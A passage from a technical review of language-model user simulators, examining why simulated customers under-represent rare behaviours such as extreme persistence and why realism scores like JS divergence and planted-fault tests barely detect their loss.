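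These speakers are common enough that even a test with a few dozen people would show the assistant's difficulties with them. If simulated customers represent such large groups badly, there is little reason to trust them to represent a group a hundred times smaller.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, where the assistant never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the US. Some of this gap is probably regression to the mean, because they used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rate. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing all five runs and making the task look impossible. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the difference between dialects, because the simulated results are the same for both groups.

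In 45 failed conversations with simulated customers, the assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% and the customer alone in 40.0%. In 45 failed conversations with human customers, the assistant was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. People misunderstand things or do only part of what the task requires, so tests with simulated customers will tend not to show how an assistant copes with a confused customer.

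### Telling the model to behave differently

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. They then repeated 50 of the tasks.

| Share of messages with | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A polite expression | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
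| Uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| A long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |

Politeness moved towards the human rate, but expressions of emotion became rarer even though the prompt asked for frustration. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. One prompt tested on 50 tasks is too little evidence to conclude that prompting can't work, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim this.

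Seshadri and colleagues tried a smaller change, asking GPT-4o to use polite expressions only once or twice per conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The prompt seems to have made the simulator's single typical customer more like the first group and less like the second, but the simulator would have to vary its customers to represent both.

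Profiles are supposed to do this, but the model may exaggerate them. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains, including mental health, travel and job applications. Their framework, RealSim, covers eight dimensions, such as what users want, how they respond to the assistant and what they reveal about themselves. For four of these, it compares the shares of each category by total variation distance,

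TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 100, as a percentage, for distributions with nothing in common.

GPT-5.2 had a distance of 58.0 for personal information when its only profile was "a human user". The distance rose to 91.5 with a profile written to suit the conversation, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. It also rose for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3. Simulated users mentioned their relationships, past and plans far more often than real users. With the detailed profiles, GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. So a profile can make a simulated user distinctive by making them talk about themselves constantly, which very few real people do.

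### Whether simulators act out unusual traits

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trait in a profile changes what a model does. It hides each trait among hundreds of other details about an invented person and gives the model an everyday task that never mentions the trait. A vegan, for example, has to choose dinner. The 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits, and each takes the form of a survey, a chat, a website or a desktop application. In the chat version of the vegan's task, the model plays a user who asks for dinner suggestions, and a scripted assistant keeps proposing meat or fish.

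The best of the 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks. If it also acted out a rare trait 84.7% of the time, a behaviour found in one in 1,000 users would appear in about one in 1,180 simulated users. This loss is small compared with the loss from averaging, which can remove the behaviour completely.

Chat was the hardest task format for 15 of the 20 models. The median model kept to the food preferences in its profile in 81.2% of the survey tasks but only 49.3% of the chat tasks, where the assistant tried to talk it out of them. This looks like the same agreeableness that makes simulated customers too easy to deal with, although the surveys and chats contained different tasks. On 140 matched situations, GPT-6 Astra did equally well in both formats, while the much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did 15.7 points worse in chats. Developers who choose a small model to save money may therefore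 get simulated users that follow their profiles less closely.

Combining traits was also harder for weaker models. GPT-6 Luna passed 74.4% of the tasks with a single trait and 45.7% of those with several, though some decline is unavoidable because the model has to get every trait right at once. This matters for simulating rare users, because they are often rare for their combination of traits.

*AgentPersonaBench* is mostly about ordinary tastes, with 1,404 tasks on interests such as food, sport and media. A model playing a vegan only needs to refuse meat a few times, but a model playing one of the users from the earlier example, who repeat a refused request 30 times, needs to behave oddly for a whole conversation. If it has a 95% chance of keeping this up at each turn, it has only a 21% chance of doing so for all 30 turns. A high score for everyday preferences is therefore weak evidence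 that a model can play someone who is hostile, deluded or extremely persistent.

### Base models

Kang blames many of the reported failures on using an assistant to play the user, not on language models in general. A base model learns by minimising KL(P ‖ Q), where P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people write, so training pushes the model to keep rare behaviour possible, though only weakly when the behaviour is very rare.

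Kang reports that base models predict what people say in conversations better than their assistant versions do, and preserve more variety in wording and meaning. To create profiles, he has a base model write life stories in response to open requests such as "Tell me about yourself", then puts these stories at the start of the text the model continues. Base models matched opinion survey results more closely with these stories than with other kinds of profile, including for under-represented groups. However, answering a survey is much simpler than talking to an assistant for an hour.

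The main difficulty with base models is control. They continue text and don't reliably follow instructions, so a simulated customer may forget what they wanted to return. Kang's solution is to pair two models. The base model writes N possible messages, and an assistant model selects the one with the highest score:

û = argmax s(u, c),

where u is a candidate message, c is the conversation so far, and s is the assistant model's score. This should keep the user on the subject, but it could bring the original problem back. Suppose that after a bad reply the base model writes a furious message half the time, and that the assistant model always scores a calm one higher. With five candidates, the user is furious only if all five are, which happens 3% of the time. A developer could reduce this risk by having the assistant model reject only messages that make no sense and then choosing among the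 others at random.

### Training on real users' messages

Another remedy is to show the model how real users write. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a test by Google in which people shopped for clothes with one of two assistants, without knowing which. One was helpful, and the other was designed to misread keywords and search badly. The test produced more than 4,000 conversations, and participants reported their satisfaction and frustration at every turn.

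The researchers then built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One had only general instructions, one saw similar real conversations before each message, and one was trained on real conversations. To test whether the simulators would react realistically to something new, the researchers took all the conversation data from the helpful assistant, then had the simulators talk to the bad one. The simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient. The other two became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more recommendations.

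The simulator that was only given examples needed no extra training, so an assistant model can evidently play an annoyed customer if it is shown how real customers write. However, a classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones still recognised nearly all the simulated ones. The results also cover only the overall rise in frustration, so they don't show whether the simulators reproduced the few people who become furious.

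RealSim also reports evidence in favour of training on real messages. UserLM-8b, which was trained on WildChat, had a distance of 6.7 from real users in how it responded to the assistant, compared with 25.4 to 45.4 for the six simulators that relied on prompts. It had an advantage because some of the test conversations also came from WildChat. It was less good at varying its behaviour by subject. Real users expressed sadness more often when they wanted a song or poem than when they wanted a brand name, and UserLM-8b did not reproduce this pattern. Across the 16 domains, its emotions had a correlation of 0.47 with those of real users, the lowest of the seven simulators, although its overall mix of emotions was among the closest to theirs.

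Zhou and colleagues found almost the opposite on τ-bench. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on their index, well below the best general-purpose model, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The assistant also succeeded less often with each of the four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble with complicated instructions, not to greater realism. The two results are compatible because UserLM-8b was trained on open-ended chats, similar to those in RealSim, while a τ-bench customer has to remember an order, several conditions and what to do if the first choice is unavailable.

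Safeguards against a small model's errors can also remove rare behaviour. Liu, Yun and colleagues followed the recommendations of UserLM-8b's developers and rejected any message with fewer than 3 or more than 25 words, and any exact repetition of an earlier message. They also ended every simulated conversation after ten turns. Under these rules, the man with the letter can't write "half that" or paste in a long paragraph, and nobody can repeat a refused request 30 times, so testers would never see these behaviours even if the trained model could produce them.

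### Separating this loss from averaging

Let p be the real prevalence of a behaviour, a the probability that it survives in a user's profile, and b the probability that the simulator acts it out if it does. Unless the simulator invents the behaviour for other users, its prevalence in the simulated population is

p · a · b.

Averaging within groups makes rare behaviour less common in simulated users' profiles, and the language model's own tendencies reduce it further when the model acts out those profiles. If a behaviour falls from one in 1,000 real users to one in 10,000 simulated users, the tenfold drop doesn't show how much each step contributed, so the developer can't tell from it whether to fix the profiles or replace the model.

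An experiment could measure the two separately with the earlier example of 100 users, two of them extremely persistent. The assistant would always refuse, and conversations could be any length. The researchers would write one profile from a persistent user's conversation and another from the whole group. They would give both profiles to an assistant model, to a model trained on real users' messages, and to people playing the role. With 200 conversations for each combination of model and profile, they could estimate how often the behaviour appears to within about 7 percentage points. They would need fewer conversations with people, who are included to check that someone can follow the profile at all.

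If the assistant model repeats the request 30 times with the individual profile but never with the group profile, averaging is the cause. If people follow the individual profile but the assistant model gives up after three attempts, the model is the cause. Both causes could be present, and then fixing only one would achieve little.

A third profile would describe the group but add that 2% of its members repeat a refused request 30 times. The model then has to produce this behaviour in only one conversation out of 50, without access to the others. In 2,000 conversations, about 40 simulated users should show it. If none do, a more complete group profile won't help, and the developer has to draw individual members at random instead.

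## Whether realism scores notice missing rare behaviour

Losing rare behaviour, in the profiles or in the model that acts them out, would matter less if developers could detect the loss from a realism score. Scores that compare the shares of each kind of behaviour reveal large differences in common behaviour, but they barely change when a behaviour shown by 0.2% of users disappears completely.

### From conversations to 500 clusters

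Mehri and colleagues built a score to compare real and simulated WildChat users. They sampled 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations and scored the two tasks separately.

First, a language model reads each conversation and describes the user's behaviour under six headings. Four cover how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant, gives background and writes. For the other two, the model gives each message standard labels, such as "inform" or "request". The model is told to write terse bullet points and avoid words that reveal the topic. It might describe the man with the cover letter as giving short commands, adding requirements one at a time and correcting errors without pleasantries.

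A second model turns the description into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Principal component analysis then shortens the vectors by keeping the directions in which they vary most, enough to account for 90% of the total variance. K-means sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters. P is the share of real conversations that fall in each cluster, and Q is the same for simulated conversations. Mehri and colleagues use P and Q to calculate forward KL (KL(P ‖ Q)), backward KL (KL(Q ‖ P)) and the JS divergence.

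Rare behaviour can be lost before this calculation begins. A few bullet points about a long conversation may leave out the one message in which the user was desperate. If only ten of 5,000 users differ from the others in some direction, that direction contributes little variance and may be dropped. The clusters, which average ten real and ten simulated conversations each, are also large enough to hide rare behaviour. Suppose ten very persistent users share a cluster with 30 ordinary ones. A simulator that puts 40 ordinary users in this cluster gets the same score as one that reproduces the ten persistent users.

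The evidence that the clusters are meaningful comes mostly from common behaviour. In the odd-one-out test, 15 annotators judged 25 sets of three descriptions and were right 86.7% of the time. They agreed well with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement), but 25 sets can cover at most 50 of the 500 clusters. Mehri and colleagues repeated the analysis with between 50 and 2,000 clusters, and the simulators' JS ranking hardly changed (rank correlations were at least 0.98). This makes the ranking more trustworthy but also suggests that common behaviour determines it. With 50 clusters, the average cluster holds 2% of the conversations, so most behaviours with a prevalence of 0.2% can't have their own cluster.

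### How far 24 simulators are from real users

Mehri and colleagues set a baseline by matching each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. They then tested 22 general-purpose language models and two models trained to play users. The table gives the JS divergence from real users for some of these models, and for two pairs of models in which a random draw decided which one played the user in each conversation.

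| Who played the user | Coding | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other real users (baseline) | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |

The best single simulator scored 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, roughly nine and twenty times the baselines. The 0.411 may understate the gap, because UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat conversations that overlap with the test data. If Mehri and colleagues used natural logarithms, the maximum score is 0.69, which would mean that the writers simulated by Qwen3.5-2B shared almost no clusters with real ones. Part of the gap may come from the assistants, since the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model.

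The clusters also show what a simulator gets wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated programmers were too friendly and grateful, and too rarely terse or authoritative, so too few resembled the man with the letter. Mehri and colleagues found these patterns by extracting typical words from the descriptions in the top 100 clusters. To reduce noise, they kept only words that occur in at least 50 descriptions. This is sensible for finding common habits, but it excludes words specific to a behaviour found in only ten conversations.

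Combining simulators helps if they have different faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro combined with GPT-5.4 did better on both tasks than either did alone. Gemma-4-31B-it combined with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.346 on coding, worse than Gemma's 0.297, because the two make similar mistakes. Combining simulators can also preserve rare behaviour, though the score hardly reflects this. If one simulator produces a behaviour at its real prevalence of 0.002 and the other never does, the pair produces it at 0.001. A tester who runs more conversations can still find the failures that the behaviour causes.

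### When one behaviour in 500 disappears

Suppose ten of the 5,000 real users repeat a refused request 30 times, and k-means gives them a cluster of their own. This is the best case for the score. Suppose also that a simulator never produces this behaviour but is otherwise perfect, so each of its other clusters is very slightly too large. In the missing cluster P is 0.002, Q is 0 and their midpoint is 0.001. This cluster contributes

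½ · 0.002 · log(0.002 / 0.001) = 0.00069

to the JS divergence, and the other clusters together add less than 0.000001. The divergence therefore rises from 0 to about 0.0007, or one-fortieth of the real-user baseline for coding. With base-2 logarithms, the rise would be 0.001.

It would also be hard to distinguish this rise from chance. Two random samples of n conversations from the same population, sorted into k clusters, have an average JS divergence of approximately

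(k − 1) / (4n).

With 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations in each sample, the expected divergence from sampling noise alone is 0.025, so the real-user baselines may consist mostly of noise. The divergence would also vary between pairs of samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.0016. Drawing a different sample of users could easily change the score more than losing the behaviour would.

A larger sample would make a missing rare behaviour detectable in an otherwise nearly perfect simulator. With 50,000 conversations on each side, the standard deviation falls to 0.00016, so a rise of 0.0007 would stand out. But none of the 24 simulators is close to perfect, and if a developer compares two of them, small differences in common behaviour will easily outweigh the loss of one rare behaviour.

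Mehri and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell real users' vectors from simulated ones. It was right 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator, which is strong evidence that current simulators differ from real users. But the classifier would be no better at detecting a missing rare behaviour. If a simulator were perfect except for this omission, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

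Oversampling very persistent users also lowers apparent realism. Including them at ten times their real share raises the JS divergence by 0.0043, about six times as much as omitting them does. A developer who picks the population with the lowest divergence would therefore choose one with no very persistent users over one with ten times too many. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that differences from real users can be desirable in stress tests, and that their method doesn't separate these from undesirable ones.

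### How smoothing hides a missing behaviour

Forward KL should be much more sensitive to a missing behaviour, but how much more depends on the smoothing that keeps it from becoming infinite. Mehri and colleagues describe theirs as "Laplace smoothing with α=1/k", which could mean adding 1/500 to the number of conversations in each cluster or to each cluster's share of all conversations. The table shows the effect of each in the same example, and of the common practice of adding 1 to each count.

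| Smoothing | Apparent simulated share | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | infinite |
| Add 1/500 to each count | 0.0000004 | 0.0150 |
| Add 1 to each count | 0.0002 | 0.0030 |
| Add 1/500 to each share | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

The published results fit the last row best. Without smoothing, the JS divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, that limit is 0.129, but the JS divergence is 0.246. Mehri and colleagues evidently smoothed the KL divergences heavily and the JS divergence much less or not at all. Adding 1/500 to each count would barely change the results, but adding it to each share has a large effect because the 500 shares then sum to 2 and have to be halved. This makes each smoothed distribution an equal mixture of the data and a population spread evenly over all the clusters.

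With this smoothing, a simulator that never produces a behaviour appears to produce it half as often as real users do. Forward KL is then less sensitive to the missing behaviour than the JS divergence is, although Mehri and colleagues use forward KL to measure whether simulators miss real behaviour. The smoothing is reasonable for ranking simulators on common behaviour, where a few empty clusters should not decide the result.

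### Rare combinations and small groups

Some realism scores don't change when rare behaviour disappears. GroupPersona's behavioural score compares twelve attributes separately and averages the results, so it can't detect a missing combination of attributes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 real users are hostile, 50 are very persistent, and two are both. A simulated population of the same size could have no users who are both and still get the same score, as long as it had 50 hostile users and 50 very persistent ones.

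| | Both | Only hostile | Only persistent | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 2 | 48 | 48 | 902 |
| Simulated users | 0 | 50 | 50 | 900 |

The simulated population has the right numbers of hostile users and persistent users, so both attributes have a divergence of zero, and so does the average. The average therefore doesn't reflect the absence of users who are both hostile and persistent, even if those are exactly the users the assistant can't handle. A developer could compare pairs of attributes instead. Twelve attributes make 66 pairs, which is manageable, but the absence of these users would raise the divergence for this one pair by only about 0.0007, and a missing combination of three attributes could still go unnoticed.

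*UserArena*, the benchmark for simulated shoppers, reduces the first of these problems by comparing behaviour within groups. It groups shoppers in three ways, by how active they have been, how often they buy and how many kinds of product they look at. For each group it measures eight differences between real and simulated sessions, each from 0 to 1, including session length, how often each action occurs and prices. The group's score is

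F = 1 − (1/8) · Σ d_b,

where d_b is the difference on measure b. *UserArena* averages the groups with equal weights, so a group of 30 sessions counts as much as one of 3,000. This gives small groups much more influence than they have on a JS divergence over the whole population.

*UserArena* leaves out any group with fewer than 30 real or 30 simulated sessions. If three groups score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, their average is 0.65. If the worst group has only 29 simulated sessions, leaving it out raises the average to 0.875, so the simulator looks better because there is too little data on that group. A minimum is sensible, since a score from five sessions would be mostly noise, but the results should list the excluded groups.

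The test set contains only about a tenth of the users. It has roughly 535 sessions from people with a single recorded visit, so a group must make up at least 5.6% of these to count. It has about 5,900 sessions from people with several visits, so the minimum share there is 0.5%. A group with a prevalence of 0.1% would have about six sessions in the larger set. *UserArena* also groups shoppers by what they did before the session, so if an ordinary customer behaves very strangely once, that session stays in an ordinary group.

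Even for common behaviour, two simulators with similar group scores can differ greatly in usefulness. On repeat visits, a simulator called AlignUSER scored 0.873, and OPTD, which the benchmark's developers trained, scored 0.893. Yet when the researchers compared two ways of ranking products, AlignUSER reproduced 2% of the change in clicks measured in a test with real shoppers, while OPTD reproduced 71%. The group score can still help distinguish the simulators, since on single visits AlignUSER scored 0.642 and OPTD scored 0.869.

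### Planting faults to test the scores

Researchers can test a realism score by deliberately damaging a simulator and checking whether the score falls. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this with ten faults. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models.

They began with real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on things such as web apps, games and images. A language model wrote a profile of each user, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user in a new session with an assigned agent. They then reran the session with the same opening message, files and agent, but with one fault added to the simulator's instructions, profile or turn limit. They also asked two people to compare the two versions and pick the one with the fault. The last column shows how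 often the people were right, with half credit for "unsure".

| Fault | What the simulated user does | People correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's mistakes | 53% |
| Permanent dissatisfaction | Keeps complaining, however good the work | 51% |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | 66% |
| Early stop | Leaves after about half the original number of turns | 51% |
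| Front-loading | States every requirement at the start | 50% |
| Different goal | Asks for something else after the opening | 57% |
| No constraints | Stops insisting on firm requirements | 53% |
| Different style | Writes in a contrasting tone | 57% |
| Debugging | Diagnoses and fixes the agent's mistakes | 51% |
| Different language | Changes language after the opening | 68% |

A set of scores detected a fault if at least one of its scores fell reliably, with the 95% interval for the drop above zero. Of three earlier sets, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults and VISTA detected five, but none detected favouritism. Simulated users who approved broken work even got higher combined scores than unaltered ones, perhaps because agreeable users are consistent and easy to follow.

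Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built a new set that caught all ten. It measures fidelity at three levels:

- **Ranking of agents:** whether the reactions of simulated users rank the agents in the same order as the reactions of real users.
- **Population:** whether simulated users as a whole resemble real ones in their mix of actions, the length and style of their messages, their reactions to errors and how much of the information they supply.
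- **Individual session:** whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the real user they represent.

The third level can reveal mistakes that the population score misses. In one session, the real user wanted a YouTube channel about alternate history, but the simulated user chose internet mysteries and asked for a matching name, logo and banner. The session received full marks on two earlier scores because the simulated user was still building a channel, but it counted as a major change of goal under the new set.

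The new scores detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the scores. The scores also only narrowly detected the fault in which the simulated user left early. The population scores did not fall, and the unaltered session beat the faulty one on requirements only 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

### What the planted faults show about rare behaviour

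Every simulated user in the main test had the fault. In a second test, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replaced only some of the normal sessions with faulty ones, which is closer to the problem of rare behaviour. The table shows the probability that the new set's best score for each case rated a normal population above a partly faulty one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Fault | 10% faulty | 25% | 50% | 100% |
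| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favouritism | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Permanent dissatisfaction | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Approval of broken work | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Front-loading | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

With 10% faulty sessions, most of these results are little better than guessing. SWE-Together did better on early stops, with 0.69 at 10% and 0.88 at 25%, because it checks how many of the original user's requests the simulated user makes. But a behaviour with prevalence 0.001 can disappear if only one simulated user in 1,000 changes, which is a hundredth of the smallest share tested.

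Two errors can also cancel out, as they did in the scores for early stops. The unaltered simulator wrote more messages than real users, so cutting its sessions short brought the average closer to the real one and raised the population score. Something similar probably happened when up to half of the users approved broken work, if the unaltered simulator complained too much. A simulated population could likewise match the average number of repeated requests because most of its users are slightly too persistent, even if none of them repeats a request 30 times.

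None of the ten faults removes a rare kind of user. The early stop comes closest, since it cuts off anyone who would have persisted. A more relevant fault would replace only the few very persistent users with ordinary ones. The study therefore doesn't directly show whether the new scores would detect such a loss, but the results at 10% make it unlikely that the population scores would detect it.

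Comparing each simulated user with the real person they represent is more promising, because if someone repeated a request 30 times, the simulated version should too. But these scores are still noisy for single sessions. At a threshold that let through 5% of the sessions with individual-level faults, the best score kept only 10% of the unaltered ones, though it kept 68% of the real sessions. Human readers may not be a good substitute, since they identified the faulty session only 56% of the time overall. But they missed even many changes of language, so some of them may not have read very carefully.

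Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also used the new set to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions from 348 people. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the three levels.

| Simulator | Agent ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profiles, played by Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profiles, played by GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
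| Profiles, played by GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator was best at all three levels. MIMESIS-9B, a small model trained to play users, matched τ²-bench on the population score but did much worse on individual sessions. A developer who looked only at the population score would have missed the difference between them.

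These results provide little information about rare users. A behaviour with a prevalence of 0.001 has a 30% chance of appearing in 351 sessions. Even if one of these users repeated a request 30 times and the simulator completely failed to reproduce it, the average individual score would fall by at most 0.3 points.

### Counting rare behaviour directly

A more direct check is to list the rare behaviours that matter and count each one in both populations. For a behaviour with real prevalence p and simulated prevalence q, its recall is

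recall = q / p.

Recall is 0 when the behaviour has disappeared and 1 when it is as common as in reality. Deliberate oversampling can push recall far above 1, so the developer should first weight the simulated users back to their real shares.

The labels should be independent of the method that built the population. A check that used GroupPersona's twelve dimensions couldn't reveal that despair was missing, because none of them records it. The developer should define each behaviour precisely, such as "repeats a refused request at least ten times", and look for it in conversations that nobody used to write the profiles. A language model can search the log, but human reviewers should read everything it flags. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary conversations, they would read only about 25 false alarms in 5,000. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, both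 real and simulated, to estimate how many cases the model misses in each set.

The count needs a confidence interval because rare behaviour produces few cases. Suppose people find ten cases in 5,000 real conversations. The table shows what different counts in 5,000 simulated conversations would mean, assuming the labels are correct and the conversations are independent.

| Simulated cases | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
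| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.13 to 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.37 to 2.7 |

The first row shows the same loss that raised the JS divergence by only 0.0007. If the behaviour were equally common in both populations, the chance that all ten cases would come from the real population would be 1 in 1,024. So the same 10,000 conversations provide strong evidence of the loss when a developer counts this behaviour on its own, but hardly any when its contribution to the divergence is added to those of 499 other clusters.

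The developer has to choose the behaviour before looking at the counts, because among 500 clusters of ten conversations each, there is a 39% chance that at least one contains only real users by luck. The check is also weak when there are very few real cases. If the behaviour is equally common in both populations, there is still a 1 in 32 chance that all five of five cases are real, so that result is little evidence of a difference if the list contains dozens of behaviours.

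Running more simulated conversations is usually the cheapest way to narrow the interval, but the benefit is limited because the real prevalence is also uncertain. Ten cases in 5,000 real conversations are compatible with a prevalence from about 0.001 to 0.0037. Reducing that uncertainty requires people to label more real conversations.

A developer can also report how many of the listed behaviours appear at all, as a rough measure of coverage. If 12 of 20 appear, the share is 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81% if the 20 are a random sample of the rare behaviours in the log. Usually, though, the list will contain behaviours that a safety team already worries about. The share then describes only that list, and the developer has to read randomly chosen real conversations to find behaviours that nobody thought to include.

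## Building rare users on purpose

If no simulated user repeats a refused request 30 times, the developer can write a profile of one who does instead of waiting for a better simulator to produce one by chance. They can run it as often as they like. The simulated population will then no longer resemble the reference corpus, so the developer needs another way to estimate how common the resulting failures would be.

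### Covering the range of behaviour

Suppose again that the assistant gives way at the tenth repeat of a refused request, and that two in 1,000 real users repeat it 30 times while nobody else repeats it more than five times. If a developer matches real frequencies with 100 simulated users, there is an 82% chance that none of them will be very persistent, and the test will then miss the flaw. A developer who aims for coverage needs only seven users, who repeat the request 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 times. Three of them get the answer, which reveals the flaw, but this 43% failure rate is not an estimate of the real rate, which is 0.2%.

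Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that stress tests should aim to cover the range of possible users, because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause critical failures. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, evolves a program that writes varied user profiles for any topic.

A language model turns a short topic into a questionnaire, with two or three dimensions on which people could differ and several questions about each. For customers of a food delivery app, the dimensions might be budget and diet. A program then gives each of 25 people a position on these dimensions and expands it into a full profile. Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, plays each person and answers the questions on a five-point scale. Each person's average answers on the dimensions become the coordinates of a point. Six measures describe how well the 25 points fill the space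 of possible answers, including the size of the largest empty region and the distance between the two closest points. To improve these measures, Paglieri and colleagues ran 500 rounds of AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to edit the program repeatedly and keeps the best versions.

On ten new questionnaires, the best program covered 82% of the space. Nemotron Personas, a set of 100,000 profiles based on US population statistics, covered 73%. A program that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten to be as diverse as possible covered 65%.

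An evolved program could achieve this by inventing kinds of people who don't exist. To check for this, Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 profiles from each method with 1,000 real people who had answered the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. The middle columns show how many profiles fell within the range of the human answers and how much of that range they covered.

| Method | Within the human range | Human range covered | KL divergence |
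| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved program | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Program rewritten by Claude | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Standard generator, not evolved | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Names only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The program designed for coverage also came closest to the real frequencies. The other simulated populations consisted mostly of agreeable, similar people, so spreading people out made the population more realistic. It would not do so for a population that was already varied enough, because spreading people evenly over the whole range produces far too many extreme ones.

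The evolved profiles still missed 37% of the human range. This may be partly because 100 profiles can't be close to all of 1,000 people, but the very rare people could easily be among those missed.

Paglieri and colleagues also had the simulated people respond to a crash in which a distracted driver badly damaged their car. Those from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative, while some from the evolved program became openly frustrated. The result is encouraging, but the researchers describe it as qualitative, and measuring variety in free text remains difficult.

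### Difficult customers with ordinary requests

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to conversations with an assistant. Its method, Persona Policies, leaves the customer's task unchanged and adds instructions about how the customer communicates. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a fleece jacket. In one version he is on a crowded train, typing lowercase fragments with one hand, and in another he is a retired teacher annoyed with his tablet.

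A program writes these instructions in two steps. It first invents several customers and decides which behaviours from a list each one shows, then writes a longer description of each customer. The list started with terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. While editing the program, a language model replaced these with more concrete behaviours, such as sending a thought in several fragments or answering only the last question in a message.

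To choose between versions of the program, Chopra and colleagues ran the customers through τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, and described each conversation by 19 features of the customer's messages, such as their average length and how often the customer objects. Each version's fitness is

fitness = λ_h · H + λ_b · B, with λ_h + λ_b = 1.

H is human-likeness, the average probability that a classifier gives to the customer being a person. B is coverage, which depends on two distances:

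B = max(0, 1 − (d₁ + d₂) / (2 · d₀)).

Here d₁ is the average distance from a real conversation to the nearest simulated one, d₂ is the average distance from a simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and d₀ is the average distance between two real conversations. H and B count equally by the end of the search. The real conversations come from participants Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited to play τ-bench customers.

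The search raised fitness by 33 to 62 percentage points, depending on the domain and on the model that played the customer. In the best case, fitness rose from 0.077 to 0.693, compared with 0.783 for real conversations. Sixteen people judged whether the customers in 87 retail conversations were human. They judged 80.4% of the customers with evolved instructions to be human, about the same as for real people, compared with 46.5% of the standard simulated customers.

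But the fitness score, like most realism scores, gives a developer little reason to include very rare customers. Suppose one of 1,000 real people is unusual. Even if the nearest simulated customer were ten times as far from this person as two real people typically are, B would fall by only about 0.005. d₂ also penalises any simulated customer who resembles nobody in the reference conversations, including a customer in a crisis that none of the participants acted out.

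H can also penalise unusual people. One of the classifiers relied most on the share of very short messages and the average message length, because standard simulated customers write in full sentences. The annoyed teacher scored 0.975 for human-likeness, but a legal clerk who wrote formally and precisely scored only 0.25. People like the clerk exist, so a search that maximises H alone would tend to remove them. Coverage counteracts this if the reference conversations include such people.

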